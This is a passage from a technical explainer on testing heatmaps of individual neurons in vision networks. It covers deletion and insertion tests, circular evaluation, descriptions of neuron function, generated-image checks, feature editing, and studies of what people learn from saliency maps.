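Instability under noise should get worse, but in a limited way. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives the gradient rule for ReLUs, under which the neuron's own ReLU multiplies the whole map by 1 or 0. Noise that pushes the pre-activation below zero therefore makes W's map vanish, but crossing that threshold can't move credit between regions. A map of the pre-activation avoids the problem. For the same reason, manipulation at a constant activation shouldn't become easier merely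 because the activation is weak. Holding the activation above zero keeps the neuron's ReLU active, so any change in the gradient's direction has to come from units in earlier layers.

Integrated gradients should be affected more. With five steps, the method misses the short stretch of the path where W activates the neuron and returns a blank map. Using more steps fixes this, but not the problem with the baseline. If a real neuron has an activation of 0.3 on the black image, the scores on a photograph with an activation of 0.2 add up to −0.1, so the map explains why the neuron fires less on the photograph than on black. The same baseline would only slightly distort the map for a strongly activating image.

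The bias that gradient times input leaves out also matters more for weak images. On W, the scores add up to 1.05, and the bias of −1 cancels almost all of that total.

The impossibility theorem holds at any activation level, so it applies equally to weak images. But the plain gradient works only for small enough changes, and for weak images that range is smaller. Lowering x1 and x2 by 0.1 each reduces A's activation by 0.2, as the gradient predicts. For W, the gradient also predicts a fall of 0.2, but the activation can fall by only 0.05.

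Smoothing the neuron's ReLU makes its slope change gradually, but the slope still differs between strong and weak images. With softplus and β = 10, the slope is almost exactly 1 at A, 0.88 at B and 0.12 at input C, whose pre-activation is −0.2, so C's map is faint instead of blank. Softplus bends most sharply at zero, so the map still changes fastest for weak images. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) states that stacking softplus functions makes the instability around zero worse, and proposes a centred version to prevent this.

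Some evidence on maps that mostly redraw the image comes from hidden activations. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* measured how closely maps from guided backpropagation, the z+ rule and a third method matched the input in a VGG16. It started one set of maps from the largest 10% of a layer's activations and another from the smallest 10% of its nonzero ones. The two sets differed notably in the bottom layers, as expected if the starting point matters less when more layers lie below it. But the smallest activations in a layer aren't the same as the low interval of one neuron, and a map can resemble the image without being faithful to the neuron.

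## Testing a neuron's heatmap and what people learn from it

Any heatmap method can fail on a particular neuron, so researchers need to test that neuron's maps. The insertion and deletion tests described earlier work on a hidden neuron if they track its activation instead of a class score, as Han and colleagues did for SAE features. But the area under the resulting curve depends on both the map's quality and how easily the neuron switches on and off, so a score means little without a comparison.

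### Insertion and deletion in each activation interval

Suppose an image has 49 patches, and a neuron's activation is the number of patches that show fur minus 5, or zero if that is negative. A strong image with ten furry patches gives an activation of 5, and a weak image with six gives 1. The table shows the area under each curve, with the activation divided by its original value. The perfect heatmap ranks all the furry patches first, and the random figure is the average over random orders.

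| Test | Strong image, perfect map | Strong image, random order | Weak image, perfect map | Weak image, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.14 |

On the weak image, removing any one furry patch stops the neuron from activating, and removing patches in random order takes about seven removals on average to reach one. Even a heatmap that ranks patches at random therefore gets a deletion score of 0.14, which would be clearly better than chance on the strong image. A researcher who compared raw deletion scores might conclude that heatmaps work best on weak images.

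It's safer to run the test separately in each interval and to score random orders on the same images. The gap between the map's score and the random orders' scores shows whether the map is informative in that interval. The gaps aren't comparable between intervals, because even the perfect map's gap differs between images. In deletion, it is 0.22 on the strong image and 0.13 on the weak one, and in insertion it is 0.58 and 0.75.

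Removing patches in random order leaves scattered gaps, while most heatmaps highlight connected regions, whose removal may disturb the network differently. Shifting the heatmap to another part of the image gives a control with the same shape. The heatmap of a different neuron from the same layer is also a useful control. If removing patches in that map's order makes the original neuron's activation fall just as fast, the original map may mark the main object without being specific to the neuron.

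The deletion test must be changed for images with zero activation, because their deletion curve starts at zero. The researcher can measure the pre-activation instead, or remove the regions with the most negative scores first and check whether the neuron starts to fire.

### Circular tests

An occlusion map does well in a deletion test partly because both rely on covering patches and measuring the activation. The map gives its highest score to the patch that lowers the activation most when covered, and the test covers that patch first. If the map and the test use the same patches and filling, this first step repeats a measurement already used to make the map. Later steps add some new information because they cover several patches together.

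Using the same filling for the heatmap and its test can also hide a mistake. Suppose a neuron responds to dogs, and straight edges inhibit it. A grey square on the lawn adds four straight edges and lowers the activation, so the occlusion map marks the lawn as important. A deletion test with grey squares appears to confirm this, since covering the lawn lowers the activation again. Blurring the lawn instead would expose the error because it adds no sharp border.

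Optimised masks are even more prone to this problem, because the search for a mask directly raises or lowers the neuron's activation on masked images. Integrated gradients computed from a black baseline use the same reference as a test that blacks out patches, though they don't use the test's results. In each case, the researcher should test the map with a filling, patch size and grid that weren't used to make it. For a vision transformer, one option is to drop tokens instead of filling patches.

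### Removal with retraining

Covering part of an image can itself disturb a network, so ROAR (remove and retrain), a test from 2019, removes the highest-scoring pixels and retrains the network on what is left. According to Poolpol and colleagues, several heatmap methods did about as well on this test as random rankings. Later research found that filling the gaps with a fixed value could distort the results. This motivated ROAD, a test that fills the gaps with something closer to ordinary image content. If the filling looks ordinary enough, there is less need to retrain.

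Retraining would change a hidden neuron, so a researcher would have to train a separate network to predict the original neuron's activation from the reduced images. But this would measure how well the reduced images predict the activation, and the information that predicts it can differ from what the neuron uses. For example, if a toy neuron computes a = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), and x1 and x2 are always equal in the probe set, a predictor given only x2 can compute max(0, 2x2 − 1) and get every activation right. The test would make x1 look unimportant, although the neuron can't fire without it.

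### How the choice of test changes the verdict

The breast-scan study by Poolpol and colleagues includes a random order for every filling, so it shows how much the results depend on the test. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for random orders, then each method's improvement over it. Grad-SAM and Gradient Attention Rollout combine a transformer's attention weights with gradients. HiResCAM multiplies activations by gradients at each position, without averaging the gradients first as Grad-CAM does.

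| | Black patches | White patches | Image's minimum brightness | Attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order, area | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM, improvement | 0.008 | 0.077 | 0.153 | 0.176 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout, improvement | 0.009 | 0.067 | 0.149 | 0.176 |
| Grad-SAM, improvement | 0.003 | 0.036 | 0.099 | 0.100 |
| HiResCAM, improvement | −0.003 | 0.026 | 0.088 | 0.095 |

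Grad-CAM's area is nearly the same with black patches (0.347) as with blocked attention (0.336), but comparison with the random row shows that it barely beats chance with black patches. The black and white values lay outside the brightness range of the scans, and Poolpol and colleagues think such unnatural inputs probably hid the differences between methods.

The ranking also depended on the metric and on how much of the deletion curve was counted. With attention blocked, HiResCAM was slightly worse than Grad-SAM in deletion (0.417 against 0.412) but clearly better in insertion (0.583 against 0.525). Gradient Attention Rollout tied with Grad-CAM over the whole deletion curve but beat it over the first 30% of removals.

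Poolpol and colleagues also averaged each gradient method's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients, to remove their dependence on the class. Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random baseline of 0.512. Much of its advantage therefore came from class-specific information. The equivalent check for a hidden neuron is to compare its map with the average map of all the neurons in its layer.

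These results are for the class scores of one transformer, which classified only 57% of its 116 test scans correctly. Even with that many scans, the 95% confidence interval for the random order ran from 0.479 to 0.546 when attention was blocked. With ten images, the interval would be about 3.4 times as wide if the images varied as much as the scans did. Ten heatmaps are therefore usually too few to show that one method is better than another.

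### Overlap with the labelled object

People tend to trust a heatmap that falls on the object they expected. But overlap with a labelled object shows agreement with the label, not faithfulness. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained ResNet-50s to distinguish three types of brain tumour on 3,064 MRI slices. One version was also trained to make the Grad-CAM map of a flipped or cropped image match the flipped or cropped map of the original. Neither version was trained on the tumour outlines.

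| Measure | Ordinary training | Additional goal |
|---|---|---|
| Map's peak lies inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the map's total inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region-removal score (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The overlap with the tumours increased, but only one of the three faithfulness measures, insertion, improved. Deletion got worse, and the third measure, which removes whole regions in order of their average score, didn't change. The columns also describe two different networks, and one may be more sensitive to missing pixels. The study has no random-order control that could separate this sensitivity from the quality of the maps.

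The ordinary network classified about 95% of the pituitary tumours correctly, yet the map's peak fell inside the tumour on only 7% of the slices. The deletion area for this class was 0.07, the lowest of the three classes, so removing the highlighted regions quickly destroyed the prediction. The network may have relied on something outside the tumour, since earlier research on this dataset had shown that surrounding anatomy and the way people selected the slices reveal the tumour type. But the insertion area was also the lowest, at 0.43. A score that collapses when almost any part of the image is missing would produce low areas in both tests, as with the weak image in the fur example.

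Overlap between a heatmap and a labelled object can mislead in either direction. If a neuron fires because of the snow behind a husky, a faithful map lies outside the region labelled "dog". A map that only traces outlines may cover the dog well but have nothing to do with the neuron. Overlap can also fail to show which explanations are better. Gu and colleagues had a language model describe 200 SAE features from four combinations of evidence, then measured how well the described regions overlapped the active patches. The overlap stayed between 0.23 and 0.25, but when the model used the same evidence directly to predict which of two bird photographs activated a feature more, its accuracy ranged from 63.4% to 72.9%.

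### A hypothesis for the whole activation range

A faithful heatmap shows a region, but the reader still has to put into words what the neuron responds to, and those words can be too broad or too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with six images (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that fires only on pets. "Animal" is too broad, but it fits every image that activates the neuron, so a check limited to those images can't distinguish it from "pet". "Dog" is too narrow. Since every dog activates the neuron, someone who checks only dog pictures won't find out that cats do too.

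They turned this into two checks on the measures that researchers use to score descriptions. The missing-labels check deletes a random half of a correct description's labels, as if the description were too narrow. The extra-labels check adds false labels until the total doubles, as if it were too broad. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both cases. The table shows how often the score fell for real neurons in vision and language models.

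| Measure | Score fell with labels missing | Score fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of active images that show the concept | 98.7% | 0% |
| Share of the concept's images that activate the neuron | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Overlap (IoU) | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation over a uniform sample | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, half top images and half random | 87.8% | 60.3% |

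Only 5 of the 18 measures passed both checks on real and simulated neurons. They were correlation, IoU, cosine similarity and two measures that combine the first two rows of the table (F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve). Most failures came from rare concepts. Suppose a neuron fires on exactly the 100 dog pictures among 10,000 images, and the extra-labels check falsely labels another 100 images as dogs. A test that uses the 25 strongest images and 25 random ones has a 78% chance of including none of the false labels, in which case the score doesn't change.

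A person checks the first row of the table by looking at top-activating images and asking whether the description fits them. Heatmaps may help the reader see that all these images contain fur, but they can't show the furry images that don't activate the neuron.

Passing both checks is necessary but doesn't prove that a measure is good. Oikarinen and colleagues also used neurons with known functions, such as a classifier's output neurons, to test whether each measure ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88 out of 1, while the share of active images that show the concept scored 0.67. Measures that kept the activation values generally did somewhat better than those that reduced them to "active" or "inactive".

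A hypothesis should therefore predict how strongly the neuron fires, including on images that activate it weakly or not at all. For the toy neuron, "wheel" fits every activating image but also predicts activity on a lone wheel, where the activation is zero. "Wheel and window together" removes that error but doesn't explain why the activation is 1 on one image and 0.2 on another. To explain that, the reader would have to add that a smaller wheel or window lowers the activation.

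Language models can test such graded predictions. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a model reads captions of image patches, each with an SAE feature's activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and writes an explanation of the feature. A simulator then uses the explanation to predict activations. In one example, the activation is 5 for a patch of grass and 6 for a patch of cloudy sky. Each caption describes only its own patch, so the captions can't reveal whether the feature marks the background around a bird, which a heatmap over the whole photograph might show.

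### Testing a concept with generated images

A description can fit the probe set by accident, so it's useful to test it on new images. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, have an image generator produce them:

1. Keep neurons whose 99th-percentile activation is at least ten times their median, and take each one's 20 strongest images.
2. Crop each image to its most active region, group similar crops, and use CLIP to find two concepts for each group.
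3. Generate images from each concept and run them through the network.
4. Compute the activation rate, the share of generated images whose activation exceeds the level that only 1% of the probe images reach.

The images that most strongly activated one ResNet-18 neuron suggested both "curly dense coat" and small round whiskers, and a heatmap could easily have covered both. Generated images of the coat had an activation rate of 0.98, compared with 0.26 for the whiskers, so the whiskers probably only appear alongside the coat.

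On a ResNet-50, the mean activation rate was 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect, hence the claimed improvement of roughly 1.5-fold. But the 86% is the mean after the method discards concepts with below-average activation rates. Without discarding any, the mean was 73%, or about 1.3 times that of CLIP-Dissect.

The activation rate is the share of a concept's images that activate the neuron, so it favours descriptions that are too narrow. "Snowmobile" might get a high rate for neuron 136, which also responds to dogs at lower activations. Oikarinen and colleagues warn about this bias in tests with generated images, because images made from one prompt leave out everything else that activates the neuron. The fixed 1% threshold also excludes weaker responses. A researcher could test a hypothesis about a middle interval by generating images of the hypothesised concept and counting how many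 produce activations within that interval.

The test works only if the generator can draw the right kind of picture. The mean activation rate was 75% for a network trained on satellite images and 84% for one trained on ordinary scenes. The generated pictures differed visibly from real aerial views in perspective and texture, so a correct concept might fail the test because of how the generator draws it.

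### Editing a feature and decoding the result

Gu and colleagues work in the other direction, by changing an SAE feature inside the network and decoding the result into an image. If h is a patch's vector, z the feature's activation there and w the feature's direction in the SAE decoder, the edited vector is

h′ = h + (γ − 1) z w.

Setting γ to 0 removes the feature's contribution, and setting it to 2 doubles it. The formula adds to the original vector only the change in that contribution, so it doesn't introduce the SAE's errors in rebuilding the rest of the vector. The edited vectors then pass through the remaining encoder layer and a decoder that turns them into a picture.

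In one bird example, the photographs that activated a feature strongly and weakly did not show whether it responded to pale tail feathers, the pose of the tail or a bird in flight. The heatmap's hot spot would have been in much the same place in all three cases. Increasing the feature's activation made the tail whiter, which favoured the first explanation.

The decoded picture doesn't always contain the requested change. Gu and colleagues ran the pictures back through the network and found that the feature's activation had moved in the intended direction for only 64.4% of edits to patch features. For class-token features, which they edited through a combination of patch features, it moved as intended in 87.0% of edits. Researchers should therefore check the new activation before interpreting the picture.

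The accuracy gains from edits reported earlier also come from a restricted test. In every pair of images, the weaker activation was less than 15% of the stronger one, so the test doesn't show whether the explanations help when both images activate the neuron moderately. Gu and colleagues also excluded features with more than 20% of their activation on the background. That probably removed many features of the "Elsewhere" type, whose heatmaps are especially easy to misread.

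### Neurons with a known function

MAIA is a system in which a language model writes short programs to run a series of experiments with generated and edited images. In the version used in *AnyBottle* (2026), it can retrieve the images that activate a neuron most strongly, generate pictures from text, edit pictures, and get the neuron's activation values and activation maps for any of them. It is instructed to run small experiments, with one to three prompts or edits each, and has to reach a conclusion after 25 rounds. It could, for example, test Han and colleagues' "Despair" feature by painting out the pills and the face separately. But the only real images it can retrieve are those with the strongest activations, so it may never form a hypothesis about weaker responses.

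In tests for *Beyond Top Activations*, MAIA initially produced no description for about 10 neurons of a ResNet and 20 of a vision transformer. The researchers also tried several freely available models in place of GPT-4o, but these either failed to write working code for MAIA or lost track of the images.

A synthetic neuron is a program that imitates a neuron with a function its designer has chosen. Because the function is known, synthetic neurons can test whether a person or a system draws the right conclusion. An object detector can supply the activation, such as its confidence that an image contains a dog, and the dog's outline can serve as the activation map. Combining two detectors gives a neuron that fires for dogs or trains, or one that fires for dogs only when a ball is present. A reader who describes either neuron only as "dog" has made a measurable error. However, synthetic neurons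 are tidier than real ones and have no confusing weak activations unless the designer adds some.

A researcher can also add a known cause to a real network. In *SPADE*, Soltani Moakhar, Iofinova and Alistarh (2023) trained classifiers on some images with added "Trojan" patches, such as a fish emoji, that made the network predict a chosen class. Since the patch caused the prediction, a correct heatmap had to highlight it.

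SPADE simplifies a network before the heatmap is drawn. It runs altered copies of one image through the network and removes as many weights as possible while keeping each layer's outputs nearly the same. In a test with planted patches, this cut the average error in finding the patch from 9.91% to 4.22% across ten heatmap methods. The researchers had tuned the amount of pruning on images where they knew the right answer, which isn't possible for most hidden neurons. The planted patch is also compact and has a strong effect, so success with it doesn't show that a method can find evidence spread over several regions.

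### What people learn from the pictures

People can still learn nothing from a heatmap that passes all these tests. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann and Borowski (2021) tested people's understanding of hidden units by asking them to predict how covering part of an image would change a unit's activation. Synthetic images that strongly activated the unit gave people no substantial advantage over simpler aids, such as photographs from the dataset, either in a large online experiment or in measurements with experts. The task would suit neuron heatmaps well, because people who know which regions matter should be able to predict the effect of covering them.

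In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues tested how well attribution maps helped 1,150 people understand whole models. Each method's usefulness varied widely across three realistic scenarios, so a method that helps people with one kind of question may be no use for another. Because the study tested maps for whole models, its results may not hold for hidden neurons.

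In a smaller study for *SPADE*, people had to find the part of a photograph that mattered most for a class prediction. They were right 69.8% of the time with class-neuron visualisations from the pruned network and 56.7% of the time with those from the original network. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues determined the correct regions on the original network, so the pruned network helped people understand the original. But the visualisations were synthetic images for output neurons, not heatmaps.

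Heatmaps are supposed to help doctors notice when a model relies on the wrong part of an image. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether the maps contain the information needed for this. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from one US hospital, then tested both models on X-rays from that hospital, another US hospital and two hospitals in Vietnam. Each model made 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding.

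They scored each map by dividing the share of its heat that falls inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest fills. If the chest fills half the image and contains 80% of the heat, the score is 1.6. They then measured how often a correct positive decision had a higher score than a wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Convolutional network, positive decisions | Heat inside the chest | Model's confidence |
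|---|---|---|
| Hospital that supplied the training images | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Hospitals in Vietnam | 0.618 | 0.685 |

At the first hospital, the heatmap score was no better than guessing. In Vietnam it was somewhat informative, but less so than the model's own confidence. The researchers also combined the heatmap score with confidence, using weights fitted at the training hospital. The results ruled out an improvement of more than 0.011 at any site, and in Vietnam the combination made the convolutional network's errors harder to detect. At the training hospital, maps with more heat inside the chest accompanied errors slightly more often when confidence was equal, but in Vietnam they more often accompanied correct decisions.

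In Vietnam, 56.6% of the convolutional network's positive decisions were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half reduced that share to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest heatmap scores reduced it to 50.3%.

Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false alarm rests on strong apparent evidence in the chest, just as a correct decision does. For the convolutional network, the values in the full class map, before Grad-CAM removes the negative ones, add up to the class score, apart from a constant and a scale factor. The map spreads the evidence for the decision over the image, so it can't serve as an independent check on that decision. A neuron's activation map relates to its mean activation in the same way. If a neuron known as a wheel detector fires on a round clock, its heatmap may line up neatly with the clock.

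Both networks' Grad-CAM maps changed as they should when the researchers randomised the weights, but passing that check didn't make them useful for finding errors. Grad-CAM's peak also fell inside the region marked by radiologists at most 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for other radiologists. The study had no human readers and summarised each map by a single number. A radiologist might notice something the number doesn't capture, or might trust a wrong decision more because its map looks sensible.

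Recent tests of neuron heatmaps often use a language model to read them. In Gu and colleagues' test on 200 bird features, the model chose the more strongly activating image 70.6% of the time when it was given coloured overlays and 67.0% when it was given outlines around the active patches. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports that adding attention heatmaps raised the F1 score of feature descriptions by about 0.2 in early results. But the judging model also received heatmaps when deciding whether new examples matched the description, so they may have helped the judge rather than improved the description. The test also compared top-activating examples with random ones, which is a weak way to detect descriptions that are too broad.

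None of these studies measured what people learn from a hidden neuron's heatmap. Zimmermann and Borowski tested people on hidden units but with other kinds of pictures, while Colin and colleagues used heatmaps of whole models. A direct test could show two groups the same images from several activation intervals, with heatmaps for only one group. Both groups would predict which of two new images, or two partly covered copies of one image, activates the neuron more. The pairs should include images that activate the neuron weakly or moderately as well as strongly. A third group could see heatmaps from a different neuron, to check whether any benefit comes merely from drawing attention to the main object. The researchers should also record people's confidence, because in Achtibat and colleagues' study the group that was most confident after seeing its heatmaps had accuracy close to chance.
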